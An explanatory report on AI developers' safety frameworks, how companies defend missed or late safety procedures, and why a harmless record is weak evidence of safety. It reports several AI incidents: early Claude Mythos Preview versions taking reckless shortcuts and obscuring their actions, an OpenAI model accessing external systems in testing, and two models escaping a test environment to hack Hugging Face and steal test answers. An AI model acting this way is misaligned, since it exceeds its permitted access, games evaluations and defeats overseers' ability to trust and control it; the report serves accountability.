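# Whether safe outcomes excuse skipped or late AI safety procedures

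## AI safety frameworks and the steps they require

An AI safety framework is a set of rules that a developer publishes for itself on how it will test its AI models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds any. It covers risks such as help with making biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and models that act on their own in ways their makers did not intend. Companies use different names for these documents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

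Frameworks began as voluntary promises. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research centre GovAI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025: the three above, plus Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI.

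Most frameworks are built around a conditional promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, calls this an "if-then commitment". For instance, a developer may promise to add stronger security, controls on use and live monitoring if a model proves able to give novices meaningful help with weapons of mass destruction. The "if" is a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

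Most of the required steps serve either to find out whether a model has reached a threshold or to decide what follows. The usual sequence is evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do), internal review, sign-off by a named person or body, and a published report. Review and sign-off vary from company to company. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Google DeepMind (2025) has its staff write a safety case, a reasoned argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and makes the model generally available only if a governance body approves the case. Later that year, Google DeepMind extended such reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities, reasoning that a model can do damage inside the company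 too.

The frameworks differ considerably in how specific they are. METR found that nine of the twelve had provisions on when or how often to evaluate models, while those from Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI did not. Only seven addressed elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full capabilities. A company that never set itself a testing schedule cannot be late, so the record of missed steps will tend to come from the companies that promised the most.

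### One model from training to release

For example, Anthropic described the steps in order in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it finished in the spring of 2026. A system card is a developer's report, at release, on a model's tests and safeguards.

During training, Anthropic tested successive snapshots of the model, including a version without safeguards. Early results suggested a large jump in ability. With earlier models, staff could start using a snapshot internally as soon as it had cleared the tests run during training. This time Anthropic added a 24-hour block, during which only a small group had access and the model was kept out of internal tools in which it could act on its own. A team drawn from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They ran an automated audit of the model's behaviour, replayed a week of coding requests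 from Anthropic staff, and tried to persuade the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Research leaders reviewed the findings and lifted the block, and internal deployment began on 24 February 2026.

Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided to offer it only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work, and noted that its framework had not required this restriction. Meanwhile, in the formal risk assessment, subject specialists wrote up their findings, colleagues commented, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for the framework, made the final determination that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic held its conclusion about one of those risks, that AI might dramatically speed up AI research itself,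 "with less confidence than for any prior model". It then published the system card, although the public could not use the model.

Other steps have deadlines that do not depend on a release, so a developer can miss one even when it has no release planned. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company must publish a Risk Report on its models as a group every three to six months. Specialists draft the report, colleagues criticise it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, and the board hears of the decision afterwards. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public.

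A recent example from OpenAI shows what the first step is for. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of evaluations, it could not rule out "Critical" cyberattack ability in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI had this result while the model was still unreleased.

### Procedural and substantive breaches

A developer can breach its framework procedurally or substantively. A procedural breach is skipping a required test, review or report, finishing it late, or doing it in a weaker form. A substantive breach is developing or releasing a model without the protection that the framework requires for the model's risk. If a model reached "High" and OpenAI released it without sufficient safeguards, the breach would be substantive, even if OpenAI had completed every required procedure on time. If the safeguards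 were in place but OpenAI released the model before the Safety Advisory Group had finished a required review, the breach would be procedural.

Developers themselves distinguish between procedural compliance and substantive outcomes. Anthropic's framework provides for an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company kept its main procedural commitments, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Procedural breaches can still be very serious, and skipping every evaluation of a powerful new model would be one example. A developer can also commit procedural and substantive breaches together, and one that has skipped a test may not know whether it has committed a substantive breach as well.

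A developer can miss a step by omitting it, doing it late, or doing it in a weaker form. In October 2024, after reviewing its first year under its framework, Anthropic published a short list of lapses that arguably includes all three.

Anthropic completed one round of evaluations three days after the interval then allowed had ended. Some evaluations were weaker because they lacked some basic elicitation techniques, including "best-of-N" (letting the model try a task several times and counting the best attempt) and prompting the model to reason step by step before it answers. In one risk area, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the safety buffer that the framework described, and relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It came closest to omitting a step when it replaced some placeholder tasks in its test of autonomous ability without updating the framework,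 although one reading of an ambiguous rule required an update.

A developer that is short of time can often choose which of these lapses to commit. Anthropic said it spent the three extra days on better elicitation, so in effect it accepted a late test to avoid a weak one. Outsiders probably find a weak test the hardest of the three to notice. Anyone can check a date or look for a missing report, but a poor evaluation still produces a score, and a reader has to know a fair amount about the method to see that the score is too low.

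Whether a developer has breached its framework depends on the version in force at the time. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and Google DeepMind lists four between May 2024 and April 2026. A developer that drops a requirement before it falls due has not breached the framework. A framework may also give the developer discretion over how much testing a model needs, and leaving out a test within that discretion is not a breach. In the system card for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic notes that for models that do not push the frontier it may leave out some laborious investigations because they are unlikely to change the risk assessment. It gives the example of the uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

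The reasoning behind that rule is close to the idea of a minor step, which is important later in this report. A minor step is a required step whose omission, taken alone, is expected to change the risk very little. This depends on what the developer had reason to believe beforehand, so a step does not become minor because skipping it happened to cause no harm. The definition does not settle how much the risk changes when a developer misses many such steps, or the same one repeatedly. The work a step takes does not determine whether it is minor. An uplift trial takes a lot of work but may be minor for a weak model, while a one-line sign-off may be the only thing that stops a dangerous release.

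### Four combinations of step and outcome

A required step is either done on time or not, and the outcome is either safe or harmful, so there are four possible combinations. "Harmful" here covers any damage or dangerous event of the kind the framework is meant to prevent.

| | Safe outcome | Harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Step kept | The framework appears to have worked, or there was no danger to begin with | The step failed to catch the danger, or the danger came from elsewhere |
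| Step missed | The disputed case | A lapse that hardly anyone would defend |

There are real examples for the top right corner. Anthropic carried out its new 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and went ahead. Staff then recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. Those versions took reckless shortcuts, pushed through technical obstacles in dangerous ways and at times tried to obscure what they had done. Anthropic acknowledged that the review had missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only later, under monitoring. It said this was partly because the review had not tested the model hard enough in long sessions of independent work. Anthropic judged the risk "ultimately manageable", so it is debatable which column the case belongs in. OpenAI provides a clearer example. According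 to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards.

The dispute is over whether a good outcome wholly or partly excuses a step that the developer missed. A bad outcome does not put a developer in breach if it completed the step, and nobody would infer from the Mythos incidents that Anthropic skipped its review.

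Most breaches of AI safety frameworks that come to light have caused no harm, because the frameworks deal with catastrophes and no publicly known catastrophe has followed from a skipped evaluation or a late report. For example, Anthropic listed lapses of its own in October 2024 and judged that each had posed minimal risk.

Another reason is that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks "so far remain limited", as Bengio and colleagues found. They attribute this to most frameworks being recent, public information being scarce, and the lack of standardised external audits. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and seven of the twelve companies scored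 zero on internal audit. They concluded that many commitments were so vague that an outsider would struggle to tell whether the company had kept them. Their study covers what companies have written down, and what the companies do may be better or worse. Williams and Freund point out that even Anthropic, which had the highest score, still relies largely on reporting about itself. Under its current framework, it must promptly tell its board about a substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk, and it "may" tell the public.

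Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. But the framework a developer uses to meet its legal duties can be separate from the one that contains its original commitments. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with the Californian and European rules. Outside debate about the voluntary frameworks still depends mostly on what developers choose to disclose, and these disclosures often include the developer's own assessment of the risk.

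## What the "no harm done" defence says

The "no harm done" defence is the claim that a safe outcome or a low risk wholly or partly excuses a procedural breach. Developers rarely say this outright. They tend to mention something reassuring, such as a good test result or an improved method, and let readers conclude that the missed step was unimportant. Such a reply can rely on at least four different arguments, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

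Suppose a company's safety framework says that before releasing a new model, the company must test whether it could help someone build biological weapons. The company releases a model without running the test. It admits the lapse but asks its critics not to treat it as serious.

### Four arguments for excusing a missed step

The simplest is the outcome argument:

1. The company released the model and nobody came to harm.
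2. A company deserves blame for a missed step only if harm follows.
3. So the company deserves no blame.

Few people would accept that blame depends entirely on what happens afterwards, since that would make it a matter of luck, and none of the companies discussed below openly argued this. A more careful version of the defence treats the safe outcome as evidence that the danger was probably small all along, because something would probably have gone wrong by now if the model had been dangerous. But a few months without an incident may reveal little about the risk of a catastrophe that would be rare even if the company were careless.

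The later-test argument replaces the quiet months with a measurement:

1. In April the company ran the missing test, and the model fell well below the threshold.
2. The model had not changed since March, so it was below the threshold then too.
3. Skipping a test is excusable if the model would have passed it.
4. So the company's lapse is excusable.

It is often reasonable to assume that the model did not change between its release in March and the test in April. Its weights stay the same unless the company retrains it, although safeguards added after the release could make it do better on the test than it would have in March. It is harder to defend the claim that skipping a test is excusable if the model would have passed. The company released the model in March without knowing how the test would come out, so if the test was meant to inform that decision, the April result came too late.

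The low-risk argument uses only what the company knew at the time:

1. In March the company had good evidence that leaving out the test would add very little risk, for instance because the model was a weaker version of one that had already passed.
2. Leaving out a step is excusable when a company has such evidence.
3. So the company's lapse is excusable.

This amounts to saying that the test was a minor step. Unlike the outcome argument, this defence could still be made if someone later misused the model, because the company could maintain that its decision had been reasonable. Its strength depends largely on where the evidence came from. A company that first estimates the risk after someone has noticed the breach already knows that nothing has gone wrong, and its estimate may rely on results that only the skipped test could have supplied. Even good evidence of low risk may not be enough.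 Risks that are negligible one at a time may add up, and outsiders may want a company to keep its promises for reasons that have little to do with the danger of one model.

For the better-test argument the story has to change a little. The company does run the test, but late or in a different form from the one its framework prescribes:

1. By departing from the framework, the company got a more accurate result than it would have got by following it.
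2. The framework requires the test in order to get accurate results.
3. A company deserves no blame for a departure that serves a rule's purpose better than compliance would.
4. So the company deserves no blame.

If this argument works, the company did the right thing and hardly needs an excuse. But the claim about accuracy is a comparison with a test nobody ran, so outsiders generally have to take the company's word for it. Accuracy also may not be the rule's only purpose. A deadline is meant to produce a result before a certain decision, or before a model becomes much more capable, and a very accurate test can still come too late.

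### Anthropic's review of its first year

Anthropic combined these arguments when it reported four lapses in October 2024. For each one, it explained why it thought the risk was small and described what it would change.

| Shortfall | Anthropic's reason | What Anthropic changed | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval | The extra days improved elicitation | Clarified how to measure the interval and lengthened it to six months | Better test |
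| Replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without updating the framework | The new tasks gave a stronger assessment | Removed the ambiguity about whether such a change needs an update | Better test, with an appeal to ambiguity |
| Left basic elicitation techniques out of some evaluations | The risk of seriously underestimating the models was low, and an internal report had disclosed the gaps | Began tracking such gaps systematically | Low risk |
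| Did not design its tests in one area to establish a "6x scaling buffer" (room for a sixfold increase in scale before real danger) | Abilities currently improve fairly smoothly with scale | Noted the problem in the new framework | Low risk |

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the post that accompanied the new framework, adds a more general reason for the company's verdict of "minimal risk", which is that its evaluations still showed it was "sufficiently far from the thresholds". This is the later-test argument, which relies on what the tests found once staff had run them.

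The better-test argument is quite convincing for the three-day delay, because three days is short compared with three months and better elicitation makes a test more likely to catch a dangerous ability. The argument is also plausible for the placeholder tasks, which were always meant to be replaced with something better. The framework had described the ability as completing tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and Anthropic believed that the replacement tasks measured this more accurately.

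The elicitation gaps are harder to defend this way. Anthropic inferred from its evaluations that it was far from the thresholds, but some of those evaluations had left out techniques that might have raised the scores. The company was therefore partly relying on the tests to show that their own weakness did not matter. The defence could still hold, because Anthropic thought the missing techniques would have improved performance only slightly, and a slight improvement would not close a wide gap to the thresholds. But an outsider would need to know the size of both the improvement and the gap, and the announcement gives neither figure.

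Anthropic's reason for not worrying about the buffer was temporary. The company thought the risk minimal for the time being, and added that it might need proper quantitative predictions in future. It also explained that existing techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, which amounts to saying that establishing one was impossible. That is a good reason for not having established the buffer, but it raises the question of why the framework had mentioned one.

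Anthropic concluded from the review that it needed a more flexible framework and better tracking of its own compliance. It doubled the testing interval, saying it wanted to avoid rushed elicitation, although a one-week grace period would have covered the three-day delay that prompted the change. Doubling the interval may well have been sensible, but it means a later round of tests could take five months and still count as on time. A better record of meeting the deadline would therefore not necessarily show that Anthropic's conduct had improved.

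The company deserves some credit for making the list at all, since without it there would be no reasons to examine.

### Google's updated Deep Think

Deep Think is a mode in which a Gemini model explores several lines of reasoning at once before it answers. Doshi (2025) reported in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* that the December 2025 version scored 45.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. On 12 February 2026 Google released what it called a "major upgrade", which scored 84.6 per cent. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, included several benchmark scores but no safety results. Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could use the new version the same day.

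Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the version then in force, the company carries out a further risk assessment when a new version of a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It does not have to repeat steps where an earlier assessment is "still appropriate".

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new evaluations. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the group's account of what followed. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson said Google had also done additional evaluations, which "confirm that the model was safe to launch". A week after the Deep Think release, Google released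 a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own model card (Google's term for a system card). The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, the public had used an unannounced frontier model for a week while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also concluded that Deep Think was a way of running Gemini 3.1 Pro. He reported that Google had corrected its first statement and now said that the framework did not strictly require new tests for the upgrade, but that Google had run some anyway and would share them soon.

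One of Google's two points was that it had broken no rule. The size of the jump on ARC-AGI-2 casts doubt on this, even when the comparison is with the previous Deep Think rather than the much weaker ordinary mode. Google could answer that skill at puzzles does not necessarily make a model dangerous, and that its framework leaves a safety margin for new versions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains that if a model stays below an "alert threshold", Google assumes that models developed before the next regular tests will not reach the dangerous level above it. But that assumption could not have covered cyberattacks, because Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold for them.

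Google also said that additional evaluations had confirmed the model was safe. The strength of this defence depends on when Google ran them. If it ran them before 12 February, it had the evidence when it decided to launch, and at worst it was late in publishing. If it ran them afterwards, it was making the later-test argument. The spokesperson's wording fits either possibility. The model card covers a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode" but dates the results only to February 2026.

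The results were reassuring. The model stayed below the alert thresholds for weapons, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. In cyberattacks it was above the alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had been, but below the dangerous level, and Deep Think mode did not appear to add any ability. The largest reported change was on a set of AI research tasks, where the average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27 times a human baseline. So Google was probably right that the model was safe to launch by the standards of its own framework. But the Midas Project's complaint still holds, because for a week nobody outside the company could have known this.

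While people still believed Google's first account, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, in effect defended the Deep Think release as low-risk. In comments that thezvi reproduced, Brown pointed out that a model's abilities now depend heavily on how much computing power the user devotes to each answer. If Deep Think was only a convenient way to apply more computing power to an existing model, then anyone willing to build a similar system could already get the same abilities, and the release changed little. Brown thought the real fault was that the frameworks didn't account for this. His argument was reasonable for an upgrade that only added computing power, but this one also involved a new model, which a model card published at launch would have made clear.

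Google had given a similar reply a year earlier. It released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a model card, but said that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming (Fortune, *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card*, 2025). That August, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google's models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo "rigorous safety checks", some by outside testers (*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025). If Google did test the model before release, this is a better defence than pointing to a reassuring test run afterwards. Without a report, however, readers cannot tell whether only the report was late or the testing was too, so they have to trust the company.

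### Denying the breach

Google's claim that its framework did not require new tests belongs to a different category from the four arguments above. It denies that there was a breach. Its general form is:

1. The framework requires the step only under certain conditions.
2. Those conditions did not hold.
3. So the developer broke no rule.

A developer may instead reply that the rule did not apply, which is a claim about the rule's scope and not about harm or risk. If the reply is correct, there is nothing to excuse, and if it is wrong, the developer has not yet offered an excuse. Elon Musk's company xAI gave this reply in 2025, according to Gallagher. xAI had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9 per cent, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

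The most thoroughly argued example concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company was not certain that the model had reached that level. It applied the label as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its cyber evaluations, so OpenAI could not rule out that it was "High".

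In a table in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment of a model that reaches "High" in cybersecurity. These safeguards protect against a model that acts contrary to its makers' intentions. The column listing this requirement sets no conditions, but the column beside it, which explains the risk, includes the phrase "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy here means the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI was concerned that a model with both abilities could get past the controls that confine and monitor it.

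OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its monitoring of internal use, which checks activity only after it has happened, would not have been adequate for a formal report on such safeguards, but it argued that it did not need one. It said it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both high cyber ability and long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy, but it admitted that it had no robust test for it and had relied on rough substitutes.

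The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's Senate Bill 53. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding on autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

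The critics have the better case on the wording. OpenAI's reading has some basis in the purpose of the rule, because a model that cannot work alone for long is less likely to escape its controls. But the requirement is unqualified. A second table in the framework also lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response whenever a model combines long-range autonomy with "High" ability in any area, so the separate requirement for cybersecurity would add little on OpenAI's reading.

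Mowshowitz raised an objection in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that would hold even if OpenAI were right about the wording. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability. Mowshowitz argued that, by the same logic, OpenAI should have assumed the model was capable of long-range autonomy until it had a test that could rule it out. I think this is the hardest point for OpenAI to answer.

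According to the system card, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model before release and found that it was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Government experts presumably set those tasks, so the result does not meet OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, but it gives little reason to be confident that the model lacked that ability.

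If the critics are right, the breach was substantive, because OpenAI used the model without a protection its framework required. Neither side can prove its case about autonomy without a proper test, and Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two later models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, recalled OpenAI's February reply and asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly did have long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI answered that it was reviewing the incident and would publish a technical report. The hack does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability, but within about five months of the February reply, OpenAI had models for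 which that reply was no longer plausible.

### The defence at its strongest

A developer can best defend a missed step by combining the low-risk and better-test arguments, without appealing to the outcome. A framework requires evaluations because they help to prevent catastrophes, so there is little reason to insist on a step when it would do almost nothing towards that. Few people can judge whether a model would help someone to build a weapon, and meeting a deadline for a weak model leaves them less time to work on a strong one. So a company that understands its models will sometimes see that the quality of a test matters more than its date. If it judges this well, on the evidence it has at the time, it seems perverse to fault it for missing the date.

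Anthropic's three-day delay is probably the best real example. The company believed its models were far from dangerous, and most people who cared only about safety would have made the same choice. The frameworks already accept the principle to some extent. Google can reuse an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, and OpenAI applies its framework only to deployments with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that its existing safeguards do not cover.

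Some of the companies' critics have also supplied an argument about incentives. Discussing Deep Think, Calvin complained that companies face scrutiny if they disclose risks but not if they disclose nothing. Mowshowitz believed that OpenAI had broken its framework, but conceded in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that enforcing the framework meant punishing the company for making good commitments and for being honest about not having met them. If outsiders treat every late test as a scandal, developers may promise less.

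This version of the defence assumes that a step's only value is what it contributes on the occasion when it is due. That leaves out its contribution to safety margins, habits inside the company and outsiders' trust. The defence also assumes that the company judges risk well, even though a finding of danger can be very expensive. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original framework, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure, but outsiders have few ways to check.

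If a framework already allows discretion, a developer that breaches it has gone beyond the discretion it thought wise when it wrote the rules. Anthropic could have included a short grace period for better elicitation in its framework, and the three extra days would then not have been a breach.

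## How much a safe outcome proves

A safe outcome is some evidence that a model was never very dangerous, because dangerous models cause harm more often than safe ones. But this evidence is usually weak, and one can estimate how weak.

### What a run of harmless releases rules out

Suppose that each release of a model has the same unknown chance, p, of causing serious harm, and that the result of one release has no bearing on the next. The chance of n harmless releases in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of p that would have given such a run less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value they cannot reject is

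p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on p. When n is large, it comes to about 3/n.

| Harmless releases in a row | Highest chance of harm per release that the record still allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After a missed step, a developer can often point to only one safe release, which is consistent with almost any level of risk. Even after twenty harmless releases, the chance of harm could be nearly 14 per cent per release, because a company with that level of risk would still have a one-in-twenty chance of getting through all twenty without harm.

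The bound is a worst case, and a best guess would be lower. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how far to trust a new product when the method behind it has always succeeded before. They calculated that, if we start with no idea how good the method is, the chance that the next product succeeds after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After twenty harmless releases, the chance that the next one goes wrong would be 1 in 22, or about 4.5 per cent, which is still very high if going wrong means a catastrophe. A company may have good reasons to think its risk is much lower, but its confidence then rests on those reasons rather than on its record of safe releases.

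Counting conversations instead of releases does not make a safe record more reassuring, even though a popular model has far more conversations than releases. After a billion harmless conversations, the bound on the chance of harm per conversation is only three in a billion. But users will soon have another billion conversations, and at that rate about three of them would end in disaster. The same is true of any unit, because n trials at a rate of 3/n give three events on average, whatever n is.

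Littlewood and Strigini found a similar limit when they measured time instead of trials. If a system has run for a thousand hours without failing, an observer with no prior opinion should expect even odds of a failure within the next thousand. A clean record is therefore a poor basis for predictions over periods much longer than the record itself.

### Very rare failures

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago because they wanted flight software that almost never failed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy continuously could expect to wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they could still expect to wait 114 years, and a single failure would be too little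 data for a confident estimate.

The problem is milder for cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) cites an example from the research organisation RAND, which calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive about five billion miles to support a claim that their fatality rate is 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers. At that lower rate, about 43 people would die over those miles.

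AI developers have not agreed on a tolerable rate of catastrophes. Most people would find one catastrophe per thousand releases alarming, but it would take almost 3,000 harmless releases to support the claim that the rate is even that low.

A company can claim very low risk after a safe outcome only if it already had strong grounds to think the risk was that low. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of an engineer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. The engineer essentially has to believe the system has those odds before the test begins.

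Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) concluded in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic message was still valid. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to worry more about whether they could trust the simulation and the program that checked the answers. They also denied setting a fixed numerical limit on what anyone could show. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, so it might change for AI models too.

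### Why successive models make poor trials

The formulas above assume that the trials are independent and alike. AI releases are neither, and these differences mostly make a clean record weaker evidence of safety.

The most obvious difference is that models become more capable. If the first nineteen models were too weak to help anyone build a weapon, their harmless releases are very weak evidence that a twentieth, which might be able to help, is safe. NASA made a similar mistake before the fire that killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. Many people there believed a pure-oxygen cabin was safe because the earlier Mercury and Gemini capsules had used pure oxygen without a fire. Those programmes had made only sixteen crewed flights, so the upper bound on the risk of fire would have been about 17 per cent per flight even if Apollo had been the same spacecraft.

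Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that engineers had no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, which makes it hard to say how much of an old record carries over. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) illustrates the problem with a self-driving car, using deliberately cautious assumptions. After 200 failure-free scenarios in a new setting, confidence in the car was 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raised it only to about 0.899, and the gains were levelling off. The new setting was the easier of the two, whereas a developer releasing a stronger model needs evidence from an easier case to carry over to a harder one. The inference works much better when the new model is clearly weaker than a model that already has a long safe record.

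A developer's releases are not independent of one another, because they share staff, test methods and blind spots. If a company's tests miss a kind of danger, they will probably miss it every time. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, makes the same point about a single model's answers, which may depend on earlier turns in a conversation or on shared servers and sources. Two thousand such answers can contain far less information than two thousand independent ones. Zhao adds that changes to a model's weights, instructions or filters can invalidate earlier evidence, so a product's past record may not apply to its current version, even if the name is the same.

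A run of successes may also have a cause unrelated to safety. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) mentions that the inputs may all have been easy, or that the testers may have been generating cases that could never reach the region where the software fails. Similarly, an AI model may have a safe record because nobody with both the skill and the intention to misuse it has tried yet.

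Deliberate misuse is a particular problem for these statistics because attackers look for failures that ordinary users rarely encounter. Zhao describes a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. A customer could ignore such faults, but someone searching for them might find one quickly.

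### A quiet period compared with a test

Developers usually reply that they know more than the record shows, and this is fair. They can combine the record with their other knowledge using Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives.

In a hypothetical case, a company has released a model without running a required test. Informed people would have given the model a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance of causing visible harm within the first few months, and a safe one causes none. These numbers are invented to help compare two kinds of evidence.

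Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. Twenty of the dangerous ones cause visible harm, which leaves 80 dangerous models among the 980 that cause none. So a model that has caused no visible harm still has about an 8 per cent chance of being dangerous.

Suppose instead that the company had run the test, which catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. Ten of the 100 dangerous models would pass, along with 855 of the 900 safe ones. A model that passed would have a 10 in 865 chance of being dangerous, or about 1 per cent.

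| Evidence | Dangerous models that fit it | Safe models that fit it | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| A quiet period | 80 | 900 | 8.2% |
| A negative test | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| A positive test | 90 | 45 | 67% |

About ten quiet periods in a row would give as much evidence of safety as one negative test, and only if each period gave the danger an independent chance to appear. The test could also have come out positive, which would have raised the estimated chance of danger to two in three without anyone being hurt.

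The comparison depends on the quality of the test. A test that caught only half of the dangerous models, perhaps because of poor elicitation, would leave a 5.5 per cent chance that a model is dangerous after a negative result. That is still better than waiting, but by a much smaller margin.

How much a safe outcome proves depends even more on how quickly a dangerous model would cause visible harm. If 90 per cent of dangerous models did so within the period, a quiet period would be as good evidence as the test. This may be roughly true of a chatbot that insults its users. If the figure were 1 per cent, a quiet period would lower the chance that the model is dangerous only from 10 to 9.9 per cent. The risks that safety frameworks cover, such as help with biological weapons, are probably closer to the second case, because a plot needs a capable person who wants to carry it out, and then a lot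 of time.

A developer could say that 10 per cent is far too high a starting point for its model. If the true figure was one in a thousand, the model was already very probably safe before the quiet period, so the developer is now making the low-risk argument.

### Harm that nobody has noticed

A developer who says that a lapse caused no harm usually knows only that nobody has noticed any. Zhao distinguishes a failure from the procedure used to detect it, which can miss real failures. He cites experiments in which people overlooked some of a language model's wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions. The harms that matter most for AI safety may be much harder to see than those answers, which people had in front of them.

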